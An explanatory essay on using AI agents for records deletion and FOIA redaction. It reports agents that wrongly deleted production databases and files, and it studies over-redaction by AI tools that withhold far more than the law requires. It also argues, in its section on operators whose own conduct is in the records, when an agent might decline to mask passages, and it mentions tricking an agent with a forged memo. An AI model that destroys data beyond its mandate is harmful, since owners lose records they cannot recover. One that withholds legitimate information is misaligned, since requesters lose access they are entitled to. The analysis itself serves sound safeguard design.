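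An agent that made no wrongful deletions in 100 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an office that ran the agent every week could expect one or two failures a year, so it also needs safeguards that work when the agent fails.

### A safer way to delete

The most dependable safeguards limit what an agent can do, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction. Suppose an agent in a benefits office finds 10,000 emails whose retention period seems to have ended.

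#### Listing the records and checking for holds

The agent first makes a list of emails that may be destroyed. Each entry identifies one email, gives the schedule and class that permit its destruction, and includes a hash, a short code computed from the email's contents that changes if the contents do. Any email that fits no class stays off the list and goes to a person.

Software then checks the list against pending FOIA requests and the office's legal holds, which bar the destruction of records needed for lawsuits and investigations. Lawyers usually define a hold by subject, such as all correspondence about claims refused for lack of a medical form, so someone must work out which emails it covers. If 200 of the emails fall under the hold and a search finds 90% of them, 20 will remain on the list for destruction. Freezing whole mailboxes until the case ends is safer, though it keeps many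 irrelevant emails. The software should repeat the check immediately before deletion, in case a new lawsuit or request has arrived.

#### Separating the proposal from the deletion

The agent that proposes a deletion should not be able to carry it out. Its account can be limited to reading records and writing lists. A records officer approves the list, and a separate, simple program deletes the emails on it, skipping any whose hash has changed. This program needs no judgment, so engineers can test it thoroughly.

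Such a program would have prevented the September loss, because the live files would not have been on the list. Even a script that simply stopped after 7,332 deletions, the number of files in the mirror, would have spared at least 40,886 of the live files. Separate accounts would not have protected PocketOS if the agent could still find the powerful token. The office must store the deletion program's credentials where the agent can't read them, and restrict them to what that program needs.

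Human approval also weakens with use. The Daily WTF's comment on the PocketOS case notes that some tools stop asking for approval of an action once the user adds it to a list of permitted ones. A records officer who approves the destruction of 10,000 emails with one click provides little more protection. Reading a random sample helps if errors are common. If 1% of the listed emails were valuable, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if only one of the 10,000 were valuable, as in the option-value example, the sample would include it just 3% of the time. Sampling therefore cannot reliably protect the rare record that justifies keeping the rest. For classes like that, the office should postpone destruction or have someone read every email.

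#### Waiting before the deletion becomes final

After approval, the program moves the emails to a closed holding area from which an administrator can restore them. The right waiting period depends on how quickly people would notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours suits a working database, because customers complain as soon as it disappears. Hardly anyone would notice within two days that a ten-year-old email was missing, so records need a wait of months. A delay achieves little if nobody looks for mistakes, so the office should use that time to circulate the list, invite objections and check samples. The schedule should count the wait as part of the retention period, so that the office doesn't keep personal data longer than the law permits.

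A delay on deletion commands also doesn't prevent other ways of destroying data. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a thread on Railway's forum, the user denseflux reported that an agent setting up a new program had connected it to the existing database, which the program then overwrote. There was no backup, and Railway replied automatically that it did not restore data after such actions. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported that a command had erased the contents of a database but left the volume that held it. According to the accepted reply, this was a very different situation from the PocketOS case. Records systems should therefore save a new version whenever anyone changes a file, and delay the removal of old versions as well.

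#### Keeping copies out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it too. It should be in a separate account with its own credentials, ideally on storage that prevents anyone from erasing a copy before a set date. Dropbox's version history happened to protect Baude in this way. The office also has to test its copies, as the Swedish producers discovered. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for its customers, warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified" and recommends practising a full restoration.

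Backups make authorised destruction harder to complete. If copies of the 10,000 emails survive indefinitely in a backup, the office has not destroyed them, and the claimants remain exposed to leaks. Setting the backup copies to expire on a fixed date, such as 90 days after deletion, gives the office time to discover a mistake before the destruction becomes final. If the office has to restore its whole system during those 90 days, the deleted emails will return, and the office will need the original list to remove them again.

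#### Leaving a description of what is gone

When the destruction is final, the office should keep a description of what it destroyed. The description should include which office created the records, what work they documented, the dates they covered, how many there were, the schedule that permitted their destruction, and who approved it and when. If reviewers read a sample, it should also include their findings. A historian who finds no correspondence from 2026 can then tell whether the office never wrote any, lost it, or destroyed it under a schedule.

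The description must not reveal what the destruction was meant to protect. An entry such as "refusal of claim, depression" beside a claimant's name would disclose a medical condition even after the file was destroyed. For case files, a description of the whole series is usually enough, and the office can delete the detailed list when the last backup expires. The office should store the description where the agent can add entries but cannot change or remove them, so that a faulty agent can't erase the evidence of its mistake.

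## Deciding which passages to redact

An institution redacts a record by masking passages in the copy it releases, leaving the original unchanged. Suppose a journalist requests the emails in which a supervisor told a caseworker to refuse disability claims. The office could mask the claimants' names and medical details and release everything else. If it withheld the whole thread, the journalist would not learn about the instruction. If it altered the thread, for example by deleting the instruction and closing the gap, the journalist would have a false record without knowing it.

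Readers can challenge a redaction only if they know it was made. The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) therefore requires an agency to show how much it deleted, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. The agency may omit this mark only if the mark itself would harm an interest protected by the exemption it used for the deletion.

A language model that redacts a record by writing out a masked copy could accidentally change other text, such as by dropping a "not" or correcting a misspelling. *LLM-Assisted Detecting and Redacting Confidential Information for Government Information Disclosure* (Hasegawa, 2025) proposes this method so that the model can choose whether to mask a character, a word or a phrase. An agency can avoid accidental changes by having the model return only the positions of the passages to mask. A simple program then applies the masks and confirms that nothing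 else has changed. The program must also remove the masked words from the released file, since a black box drawn over text in a PDF can leave words underneath that anyone can copy.

### Why the same words can be harmless or dangerous

A nurse's name is harmless in a hospital's staff list but could be dangerous in a police file on witnesses to a shooting. Software that only looks for names can't tell the two apart. When McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues added a count of names to their software in *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (2014), its recall for sensitive personal information in British government records fell from 56% to 40%. They thought this was probably because many mentions of a name reveal nothing personal.

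Some details, such as phone numbers, follow a pattern that software can find without understanding the document. Adam Marshall, the FOIA lawyer, told MuckRock in 2024 that software can be very efficient at this kind of redaction, but that AI should not make decisions that depend on context. Language models have become much better at using context since then, but they still can't use context that nobody gives them.

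Harmless facts can also combine into a sensitive one, which lawyers call the mosaic effect. Suppose an office masks a claimant's name but leaves the town, age, occupation and week of an operation. The claimant is a 47-year-old nurse in a town of 20,000 adults. Perhaps 400 of those adults are 47, and if one adult in 200 is a nurse, about two of the 400 are nurses. The week of the operation would probably show which one is the claimant. An agent that judged each passage separately would release all four facts.

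Facts that are sensitive only in combination may also be in different places. One record might give the date of an appeal hearing, and a tribunal's website might list everyone who appeared that day. To prevent readers from combining such facts, an agent would have to know what the office has already released and what others have published. Search makes these combinations easier to find. In November, the US Department of Health and Human Services launched a website where tens of thousands of its records can be searched together (HHS, 2026). However, almost any fact could become sensitive when combined with another, so an agency could use this argument to withhold nearly everything. An agent that relies on the argument should have to name the other fact and say where a reader could find it.

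Events outside a record can also change how sensitive it is. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) points out that some old official comments became more sensitive once Britain had to negotiate leaving the European Union, though sensitivity more often fades with time.

### What FOIA requires before an agency masks a passage

An agent redacting for a US agency would first have to find that one of FOIA's nine exemptions covers the passage. One exemption protects medical and similar files if releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, so it would probably cover the claimant's details. Under guidance from the Department of the Interior, staff cannot withhold a passage that no exemption covers, so there is no need to ask whether releasing it would do harm.

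The agent would then have to separate the exempt passage from the rest. Department of Justice guidance quotes the rule that agencies must release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record, so one exempt sentence does not justify masking a page. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) write in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* that courts make exceptions when exempt and other information are inextricably intertwined, or when only disjointed words would remain. They say reviewers should ideally work line by line but often decide on whole documents for lack of time, and go paragraph by paragraph only if the requester appeals. An agent could check every line the first time and release text that overworked reviewers now withhold, which is one of the best reasons to use AI for redaction.

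Finally, the agent would have to consider foreseeable harm. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a court as requiring "a more particularized inquiry" into what harm the release would cause. An agent that wrote "release could discourage frank advice" beside every passage would not meet this standard, because the sentence would fit any internal email. The agent would have to explain why releasing the specific advice in each passage would make officials less frank.

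### Advice given before a decision

The deliberative process privilege, part of FOIA's Exemption 5, is a hard case for these rules. It protects internal discussion so that officials can give frank advice. To qualify, a passage must be predecisional (written before the agency adopted a policy) and deliberative (containing opinions, proposals or recommendations). The privilege generally doesn't cover facts, and it expires when a record is 25 years old.

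Suppose the benefits office were a US agency. The supervisor's statement that the team is behind on its targets is a fact. The instruction to refuse every claim that lacks the form took effect at once, so it is probably a decision, and the privilege would not protect it. But if the supervisor had sent the same words to a director with the power to decide, they would have been a recommendation, which the office could perhaps have withheld. Because the wording can be the same in both cases, an agent has to know who had authority over the matter and whether that person had already decided.

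Lawyers who know all this can still disagree about what to redact, for example in talking points, the notes that staff write for an official's public appearance. Baron et al. cite two 2018 rulings from the same federal court, which treated talking points as privileged advice in one and warned in the other that doing so would hide too many public statements.

Baron and colleagues also measured disagreement between lawyers. Baron and a second FOIA lawyer separately marked 447 paragraphs as privileged or not, and agreed on 372 (83.2%). Given how often each marked a paragraph as privileged, chance alone would have produced agreement on 49.7%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was therefore (0.832 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497) = 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The second lawyer would have withheld 229 paragraphs and Baron 166. After discussing their differences, they agreed on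 every paragraph, mostly because Baron accepted that 58 more were privileged.

### Early classifiers

People take much longer to review records for sensitive passages than to judge which records to keep. It took 25 people nearly a year to review 30,490 of Hillary Clinton's emails (McKechnie and McDonald, 2024, *SARA*). Each person reviewed about 1,200 emails, whereas the Cabinet Office thinks one person can appraise 200,000 documents a year. The Clinton review was unusually delicate, but even reviewing ten times as fast would leave most archives with far too much to read.

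Until recently, researchers mostly tried to speed up this work with classifiers. A typical classifier counts the words in a passage and gives each word a weight learned from examples people labelled. It then adds up the weights and flags the passage if the total exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more sensitive passages but also flags more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

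The Glasgow team tried this on 1,111 government records about international activities, labelled by 17 assessors, 12 of whom were experienced government reviewers. The assessors had found 104 records that could damage international relations and 86 with sensitive personal information. The classifier found only 30% of the international relations records and 56% of the personal information records, and little more than a third of the records it flagged were sensitive. It did slightly better on international relations when the team added the number of politicians and royals that each record mentioned.

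The assessors disagreed too. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.55 for records judged by two people and, on a similar measure, 0.44 for records judged by four. Nobody knew whether the existing paper-based system was more consistent, because usually only one reviewer saw each record. Later Glasgow experiments used 3,801 real government documents, which are too sensitive to share easily, so other researchers can't readily check the results. McDonald and colleagues reported that reviewers made accurate decisions more quickly when they could see a classifier's predictions, so even an imperfect classifier can help.

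Baron and colleagues avoided the secrecy problem by using records that were already public. They took 509 documents from the files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, who both worked on domestic policy in the Clinton White House, and divided them into about 2,700 paragraphs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). When they trained and tested the classifier on the same lawyer's marks on the same official's files, the best F1 scores were between 70% and 83%.

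If the second lawyer's marks are treated as correct, Baron, the other lawyer, found 160 of the 229 privileged paragraphs and flagged six others, which gives an F1 of 81%. The best classifier scored 82% on the same group of files, but it had an advantage because it had learned from the second lawyer's marks on other paragraphs, often in the same documents.

The classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar files. The best one trained on Kagan's files scored 57% on Rice's, while one trained on Rice's own scored 71%. Much of the remaining success came from easy paragraphs such as email headers. In the published comparisons without these paragraphs, no classifier trained on a different official's files or a different lawyer's marks did better than a program that flagged every paragraph.

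These experiments also tested only part of what FOIA requires. The lawyers did not consider foreseeable harm, and they treated all documents as drafts, even final ones. A perfect score would therefore have shown that a classifier could recognise privileged language, but not that an agency could lawfully withhold it.

### Language models and the same White House files

Language models don't need training on labelled files, so they might cope better with an unfamiliar office. Larooij and Graus tested this in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (May 2026), using 4,502 sentences from the same files. Other researchers had labelled 1,291 of the sentences (29%) as deliberative in any context.

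Agencies often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company, so Larooij and Graus tested whether a small model on an agency's own computer would be good enough. They compared Qwen3.5 9B, which ran on a single graphics card, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial model. Both are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The study tested eight ways of asking the model to classify sentences. The simplest was to ask whether a sentence would count as deliberative under Exemption 5. Others included five labelled examples, sometimes chosen from sentences the model had got wrong, or told the model to consider in steps whether the decision was still open and whether the sentence expressed an opinion. In three designs, one agent checked another's answer.

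The researchers thought missing a sensitive sentence was worse than flagging a harmless one, so they used the F2 score, 5PR ÷ (4P + R), which gives recall (R) more weight than precision (P). The table shows some of their results. The last row is calculated from the share of deliberative sentences.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older model trained on labelled sentences | 73% | 71% | 0.71 |
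| Qwen, simple question | 71% | 46% | 0.49 |
| Qwen, steps and difficult examples | 54% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, majority vote of agents | 77% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Gemini, simple question | 55% | 81% | 0.74 |
| Flag every sentence | 29% | 100% | 0.67 |

With the right instructions, the local model nearly matched the commercial one, which is good news for agencies that must keep documents on their own machines. But its best version still missed about 260 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 of the 3,211 sentences that weren't deliberative. Its F2 score was only slightly higher than a program would get by flagging every sentence, so an agency that chose software by this score alone could end up with a tool that withholds far too much.

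Adding a second agent to check the first did not make the local model more reliable. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which a checking agent disagreed with the first answer and a third agent sided with the checker. Changing the answer was right in 740 cases and wrong in 798. In 476 of the wrong ones, the agents cleared a deliberative sentence. Stronger models might check each other better, but an agency should test this before relying on a second model as a safeguard.

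The models may also have relied on how a sentence was phrased. Among deliberative sentences that every version classified correctly, 85% contained first-person words such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the correctly classified sentences that weren't deliberative. For words such as "could" and "should", the figures were 75% and 17%. These are useful clues, but a supervisor who writes "I think we should refuse these claims" may be giving an order rather than deliberating. The models were given each sentence without the rest of the document, so they could not have distinguished the two. Larooij and Graus suggest testing whether more context would help.

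### The State Department's cables

The State Department's AI review of diplomatic cables, a task related to redaction, began as a pilot. Classified cables are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them. In FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption*, which seems to date from 2023, three department officials explain that about six reviewers had between 112,000 and 133,000 cables to check each year and usually could not finish. There are more than 650,000 cables from 2006.

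The department trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997. This was a sensible design, because the department would always apply the model to cables from a later year than those it was trained on. The pilot used more than 300,000 cables, and the model matched past human decisions over 97% of the time. The officials estimated that it could reduce manual work by more than 65%. Reviewers would still decide on cables where the model had low confidence and check a sample of the rest.

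The 97% accuracy score means little without the share of cables that reviewers had exempted, which the officials don't give. If reviewers had exempted 3%, a program that declassified everything would have done as well. The officials also don't say whether the score includes the cables the model classified with low confidence. If it includes all of them, the model would differ from reviewers on up to 19,500 of the 650,000 cables from 2006. Some of those differences could be reviewers' mistakes, which would still lower the model's score.

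### Why past redactions are a poor answer key

When an agency tests redaction systems against its reviewers' past decisions, a system that copies the reviewers' mistakes can score higher than one that makes none. Suppose the reviewers handled 1,000 passages, of which 100 were sensitive. They masked 95 of those, missed five, and also masked 105 harmless passages. A system that copies their decisions exactly scores 100%. A system that masks only the 100 sensitive passages scores lower, because the test counts its five extra catches as false alarms and the 105 harmless passages it released as misses. Its apparent recall is 95 out of 200, or 48%.

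Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that using AI for redaction "almost guarantees" that the Department of Homeland Security will over-redact, because AI trained on existing responses will repeat their excessive redactions. Over-redaction is less certain for a language model that works from written rules. But if an agency keeps adjusting the model's instructions until its answers match old redactions, the model will reproduce the errors in them.

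The copied errors may also affect some people more than others. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019) warn that a classifier could wrongly learn to associate an ethnic group with terrorism, and the government would then close a disproportionate share of the documents about that group.

Reviewers would produce a better answer key if they judged the passages again without seeing the old redactions and then discussed their disagreements, as Baron and the second lawyer did. This is expensive, so an agency could start with the passages where the system's decisions differ from the old ones. Baron and colleagues similarly suggest using classifiers to find inconsistencies after a human review. Passages that an agency released on appeal are also useful as known mistakes, although they come only from cases where the requester was willing to appeal.

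### The health department's 2026 pilot

Some of the most recent figures on AI redaction come from an HHS pilot, which *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported on in late November. The software suggests redactions for the department's analysts to approve and gives a reason for each. In one run, according to HHS, it processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 a page. In another test, it processed 44,811 pages in just over 19 hours.

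Such speed could shorten long delays. Baron and Wilczek recall that the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, once told a court that it would need until 2074 to process a single request.

Eleven redactions a page might be too many or too few, because a page from a patient list could need fifty and a page of a policy memo might need none. HHS says the software missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers on the pages its staff checked by hand, but it doesn't say how many pages they checked. If they checked 300, up to 1% of all pages, or about 130 in this run, could still contain a missed detail, at the 95% confidence level. The reported check also covered only details that are fairly easy to recognise, not trade secrets, privileged advice or facts that are harmless alone but identify someone when combined.

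More importantly, HHS reports no measure of over-withholding. A program that blacked out all 13,089 pages would have passed the same check. HHS does claim an error rate of under 5%, but without saying what it counted as an error. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agency has 100,000 passages, of which 5,000 are sensitive. Its software has 95% recall, so it masks 4,750 of these and misses 250. It also masks 10% of the 95,000 harmless passages, or 9,500. Of the 14,250 passages it masks, only a third are sensitive, so its precision is 33%. The agency could calculate the error rate in at least five ways:

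| What the error rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Released passages that are sensitive | 250 ÷ 85,750 | 0.3% |
| Sensitive passages that the software missed | 250 ÷ 5,000 | 5% |
| All passages that it handled wrongly | 9,750 ÷ 100,000 | 9.8% |
| Harmless passages that it masked | 9,500 ÷ 95,000 | 10% |
| Masked passages that are harmless | 9,500 ÷ 14,250 | 67% |

The published figures are consistent with two readings. If under 5% of the HHS software's redactions were wrong, at most about 7,400 in the run were unnecessary. If HHS counted only missed details as errors, two-thirds of the redactions, or about 99,000, could have been unnecessary, the same share as in the example.

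In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall proposes judging AI by whether it helps agencies release as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. HHS has published evidence about speed but not about how much non-exempt information it releases when using its software.

The analysts' approval should remove some unnecessary redactions. But at five seconds each, checking all 148,813 suggested redactions would take one person about 207 hours, compared with eight hours for the software. And if the analysts looked only at the suggested redactions, they would not see the passages the software had missed.

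HHS could measure over-withholding with a small sample. If reviewers rechecked 400 randomly chosen masked passages, they would find about 20 unnecessary redactions if the true rate of over-withholding were 5%, and about 267 if it were 67%. Measuring missed sensitive passages takes more work because they are rarer. In the example, a sample of 400 released passages would contain only about one, and reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find 30.

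HHS may already have some of the data. In a privacy assessment completed in July, HHS (2026) describes Anata's redaction suite, which uses language models. The suite logs both its suggestions and the reviewers' changes. HHS doesn't say whether this is the system in the pilot. If it is, the share of suggested redactions that reviewers removed would give a first estimate of how often the software masks too much. The estimate would probably be too low, because reviewers in a hurry tend to accept what the software suggests.

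## Whose interests a disclosure decision serves

An agency that has measured how often its software masks too much or too little must still decide which error is worse, and the people affected would disagree. Suppose again that a journalist requests the emails in which a supervisor told a caseworker to refuse disability claims. At least five parties have a claim on the decision:

- The agency that runs the agent wants to obey the law at a reasonable cost and let its staff give frank advice. The supervisor would also prefer that nobody saw the instruction.
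- The requester wants the whole thread soon, while claimants can still appeal and readers still care.
- The people named in the emails want to limit what strangers learn about them. The claimant has a medical history to protect, and the caseworker may fear retaliation.
- The public wants to know how the office treats claimants, but it also needs claimants to trust the office with their medical details.
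- Future readers want an intact original and a list of what the agency masked. They cannot complain today.

One person can want some information released and other information withheld. The claimant wants the diagnosis masked but has good reason to want the instruction released, since it could reopen the claim. Requesters also compete for staff time. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) describes a wave of automated requests funded by right-wing money, so the journalist may have to wait behind them. Some Indigenous communities claim authority over records about them, which is a stronger claim than an interest in the outcome.

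### When the operator's own conduct is in the records

An aligned agent follows whoever is entitled to direct it. For most office work, that is the person who gives the instructions. In this case, that person could be the supervisor, who has a personal reason to hide the thread.

There is a good argument for having the agent obey anyway. Unlike an agent, officials answer to courts and legislators. An agent that published records whenever it suspected wrongdoing would sometimes be mistaken, and nobody could take the records back. Anyone who wanted a file released could also try to trick the agent by planting a forged memo.

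But the supervisor's authority has limits. FOIA has no exemption for embarrassment, so an agent that refuses to mask the instruction when the only reason to do so is that it looks bad is still following the legislators who set those limits. The agent also doesn't have to publish the instruction itself, since it can leave the release to a person.

Few officials would state an improper reason, which makes the problem harder. A supervisor could tell the agent to "be careful with anything sensitive", or cite the exemption for internal advice, which might apply. Masking the instruction would protect both frank advice and the supervisor, and the agent could not tell which the supervisor meant to protect. It could still require a specific legal ground for each mask and log the instructions it received, so that someone outside the office could check them.

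Archivists have long faced the same conflict with their employers. The International Council on Archives' code of ethics, adopted in 1996, requires them to consider the rights of employers, owners, users and the people in the records, and to resist pressure from anyone to conceal or distort facts. The Society of American Archivists' code also requires them to balance competing interests, and to keep restrictions to a minimum. It gives the agencies that created the records a larger role by having archivists work with them on appropriate restrictions. Both codes call for particular care with the privacy of people who had no say in what happened to the records.

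Under the codes, an archivist's duties extend beyond the employer, but the codes don't rank the interests involved. They also don't bind the lawyers and FOIA officers who do most redaction. An archivist who objects to an order can resign and explain why in public. An agency can rewrite an agent's instructions within hours, so a similar duty for an agent would have to be part of something its operator can't change alone.

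### How sure an agency must be before it withholds

Let p be the probability that a passage is sensitive, H the harm of releasing it if it is, and B the benefit of releasing it if it is not. Releasing the passage causes an average harm of p × H. Withholding it loses an average benefit of (1 − p) × B, because the public loses something only when the passage was harmless. The agency should withhold when

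p × H > (1 − p) × B,

which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + H). If H is 9 times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If H is 99 times B, it is 1%. Among passages right at the 1% threshold, the agency would mask 99 harmless ones for every sensitive one.

Different passages in a document need different thresholds. Exposing the claimant's diagnosis could do 99 times as much harm as releasing a harmless detail would do good, so the agency should mask the diagnosis even if there is only a small chance that it identifies someone. If the harm and benefit of releasing the supervisor's instruction are about equal, the agency should withhold it only if it is more likely than not to be sensitive. If a sensitive passage is also valuable to the public, H should be the harm of releasing it minus that value.

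The agency can also have a person review passages. Suppose H is 9 times B, and a reviewer who is always right costs 0.05 times B per passage. The agent should then release passages whose probability is below about 0.6%, mask those above 95%, and send the rest to the reviewer. This only works if the agent's probabilities are reliable.

### Why agencies lean towards secrecy

Officials have reason to fear improper disclosure more than its harm alone would justify. Exposing someone's medical history harms that person and may lead to press coverage and a lawsuit, but when an agency redacts a harmless paragraph, readers can't tell what they have lost.

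Suppose the harm of releasing a sensitive passage (H) is 9 times the benefit of releasing a harmless one (B), but officials expect blame for all the harm of a leak and only a tenth of the benefit lost to secrecy. They will act as if H were 90 times B, so they will mask any passage with more than a 1.1% chance of being sensitive, instead of using the correct threshold of 10%. If 800 passages each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, officials will mask all of them. Releasing them would, on average, have exposed 40 sensitive passages, a harm of 360 times B, and 760 harmless ones, a benefit of 760 times B. The public therefore loses a net benefit of 400 times B, and probably nobody complains.

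An agent can inherit this preference by learning from old redactions or by following cautious instructions from the same officials. It can also develop the preference after it starts work. If the agency halves the threshold after each publicised leak and never hears about needless redactions, three leaks will lower it from 10% to 1.25%, and nothing will raise it again. But an agent's threshold can at least be a written number that outsiders can dispute, while a human reviewer could seldom name one.

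### The Epstein files

The US Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019, drew complaints about both kinds of error. In November 2025, Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which gave the department 30 days to publish nearly all its unclassified records on him. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the law let the department withhold information on five grounds, such as protecting victims' identities, but never because of "embarrassment, reputational harm, or political sensitivity". The department also had to publish a written justification for its redactions.

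The Act covers the department's internal messages about whether to charge Epstein and any about concealing evidence, so some of the records concern its own conduct. Todd Blanche, who signed the department's letters to Congress about the release and later became attorney general, had been President Trump's personal lawyer (Ms. Magazine, *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General*, 2026). Some of the files mention Trump, and American Oversight, a watchdog group, said in an announcement carried by YubaNet that it was suing for records about alleged instructions to flag those files. Flagging could be innocent, because the Act requires a list of the officials named in the release. None of this proves that anyone masked a passage to protect the president or the department, but it explains why many readers did not take the redactions on trust.

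#### Exposed victims

In a letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice described how it reviewed the files. More than 500 reviewers worked through over 6 million pages, or about 12,000 each. To meet the deadline, each would have had to read 400 pages a day without a day off, though many pages were duplicates. The department finished on 30 January 2026, six weeks late, after releasing about 3.5 million pages. It told Congress that reviewers had spent "virtually all" of their time on protecting victims.

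The U.S. Department of Justice's written rules were cautious. Its *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) required reviewers to mask the face of every woman except Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell and well-known public figures, because reviewers could not tell from a picture who was a victim. That put the threshold for masking close to zero, so even a slight chance that a woman was a victim was enough. Such a low threshold is easy to defend, because the face of an unknown woman tells the public little and exposing a victim can ruin her life.

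Yet the department exposed many victims. *Epstein files* (Hill, 2026) reported that it withdrew several thousand documents and media files after lawyers complained of failures affecting nearly 100 survivors. One survivor received death threats after 51 entries revealed private banking details, according to PBS. *Epstein victims' lawyers ask judges to force takedown of released files* (ABC57) reported the lawyers' claim that a child's name appeared 20 times in one document and that the department redacted only three of those mentions after the lawyers reported them.

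The lawyers were complaining about names that the department already knew it had to mask but that reviewers had apparently overlooked. A lower threshold for masking would not have prevented these failures, because a threshold matters when a reviewer is unsure whether to mask something. A final search of the files for every listed name would have caught many of them without hiding anything else, although a simple text search would miss misspellings and names inside images. An agency that responds to such leaks by telling its agent to be more cautious would withhold more information while adding little protection.

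DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster, found dozens of files that still exposed survivors, witnesses or informants six months later. In one transcript, the department had masked a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Other people had copied the original release, so removing a file from the official site did not make it private again. DW also compared file hashes and found documents that had changed but kept the same names. Anyone who cites one of these files will need to know which version they saw.

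#### Needless redactions

Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions", as Yildirim recalls. Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued in April. She wanted to know, among other things, who had exchanged eight emails with Epstein about a "torture video" or sexual activity with young women, some of them minors. In June, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to justify or remove those redactions, begin reviewing documents in foreign languages, and publish its reasons for redacting. The department had argued that Phang could not sue, but it had not defended the redactions, so the judge treated that point as conceded. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that each redaction was wrong.

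A department official told KRDO that every fully masked name was a victim's, that some victims had become participants, and that no men's names had been masked. The last claim seems inconsistent with the protocol, which also required reviewers to mask some male relatives and partners of victims. But the official's point about victims becoming participants raises a real conflict. Someone whom Epstein abused as a girl may later have recruited others. Masking her name protects a victim, but it may also hide an accomplice from the people she recruited. The protocol favoured secrecy in such cases, and the Act doesn't address them directly.

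The department also redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, including the privilege for internal deliberations. These privileges are not among the Act's five grounds, and the Act specifically requires the department to release its messages about charging decisions, which are often deliberative. The department relied on Supreme Court precedent, and Phang's May motion did not ask the judge to settle the question. Whoever is right, the department used a privilege that protects its internal discussions to limit access to records about its own conduct.

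Officials handled the two kinds of complaint at different speeds. They aimed to mask a file that exposed a victim and repost it "ideally within 24 to 36 hours", according to the Salina Post (2026). Phang's lawsuit was still open after six months. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) records that an appeals court refused in late October to pause the foreign-language review. Fixing leaks first makes sense because the harm can grow by the hour, but that doesn't explain why there was no quick way to challenge a redaction.

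The files also show that secrecy can harm an agency when enough people are watching. By November, even the Republican-led House Oversight Committee was criticising the release (Scripps News, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*, 2026), but most people who request records don't have support from Congress.

#### What AI did in the review

No public evidence ties a particular error to AI. The department said in its declaration in Phang's case that its reviewers used Everlaw, a document review platform that offers generative AI tools. But it was unclear whether they used those tools on the excerpts Phang questioned, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026).

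In the local news report *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, Keough (2025) made a stronger claim, citing unnamed government lawyers. The lawyers said the department had searched nearly all the files with AI tools from the company Veritone and a program of its own, and that both often failed on large collections. According to the department's documents, lawyers marked redactions by hand while the platform highlighted names from a list. The highlighting could miss misspelled names and did not work on images or Excel files. Both accounts could be true, since software can search files that people then redact. The department's administrative record, which Sullivan ordered it to hand over by 1 December, could show what instructions reviewers received.

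The department left out documents in foreign languages because its first-level reviewers could not tell whether they were relevant. A language model might have helped by translating and sorting them, with people checking the results, so this excuse will be less convincing in future releases.

### Faster release or easier secrecy

In September 2026, the Washington Post reported that federal agencies are bringing AI into FOIA redaction. According to Yildirim's summary, the Post found that agencies will gradually use it more and that employees still review its recommendations. Other agencies have tools from Microsoft, Veritone and Google, and the health department is developing one called FRED with a contractor that the Post did not name. David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

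Changing the threshold is one way this could happen. To hide more in the Epstein files, officials would have had to instruct hundreds of reviewers, any of whom could have objected or told a reporter. With an agent, one person could lower the threshold for every request at once. Each new redaction would still come with a plausible legal reason, and a reviewer who saw only a few might not notice the change. An agency could guard against this by logging every change to the settings and regularly running the agent on the same set of test documents.

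Agencies reply that AI will "significantly reduce" processing times, which matters because delay is also a form of withholding. FedScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security ended fiscal 2025 with 245,572 requests pending and expects new automation to improve efficiency. Simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to Marshall's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Because of such delays, many reporters now use FOIA only for books.

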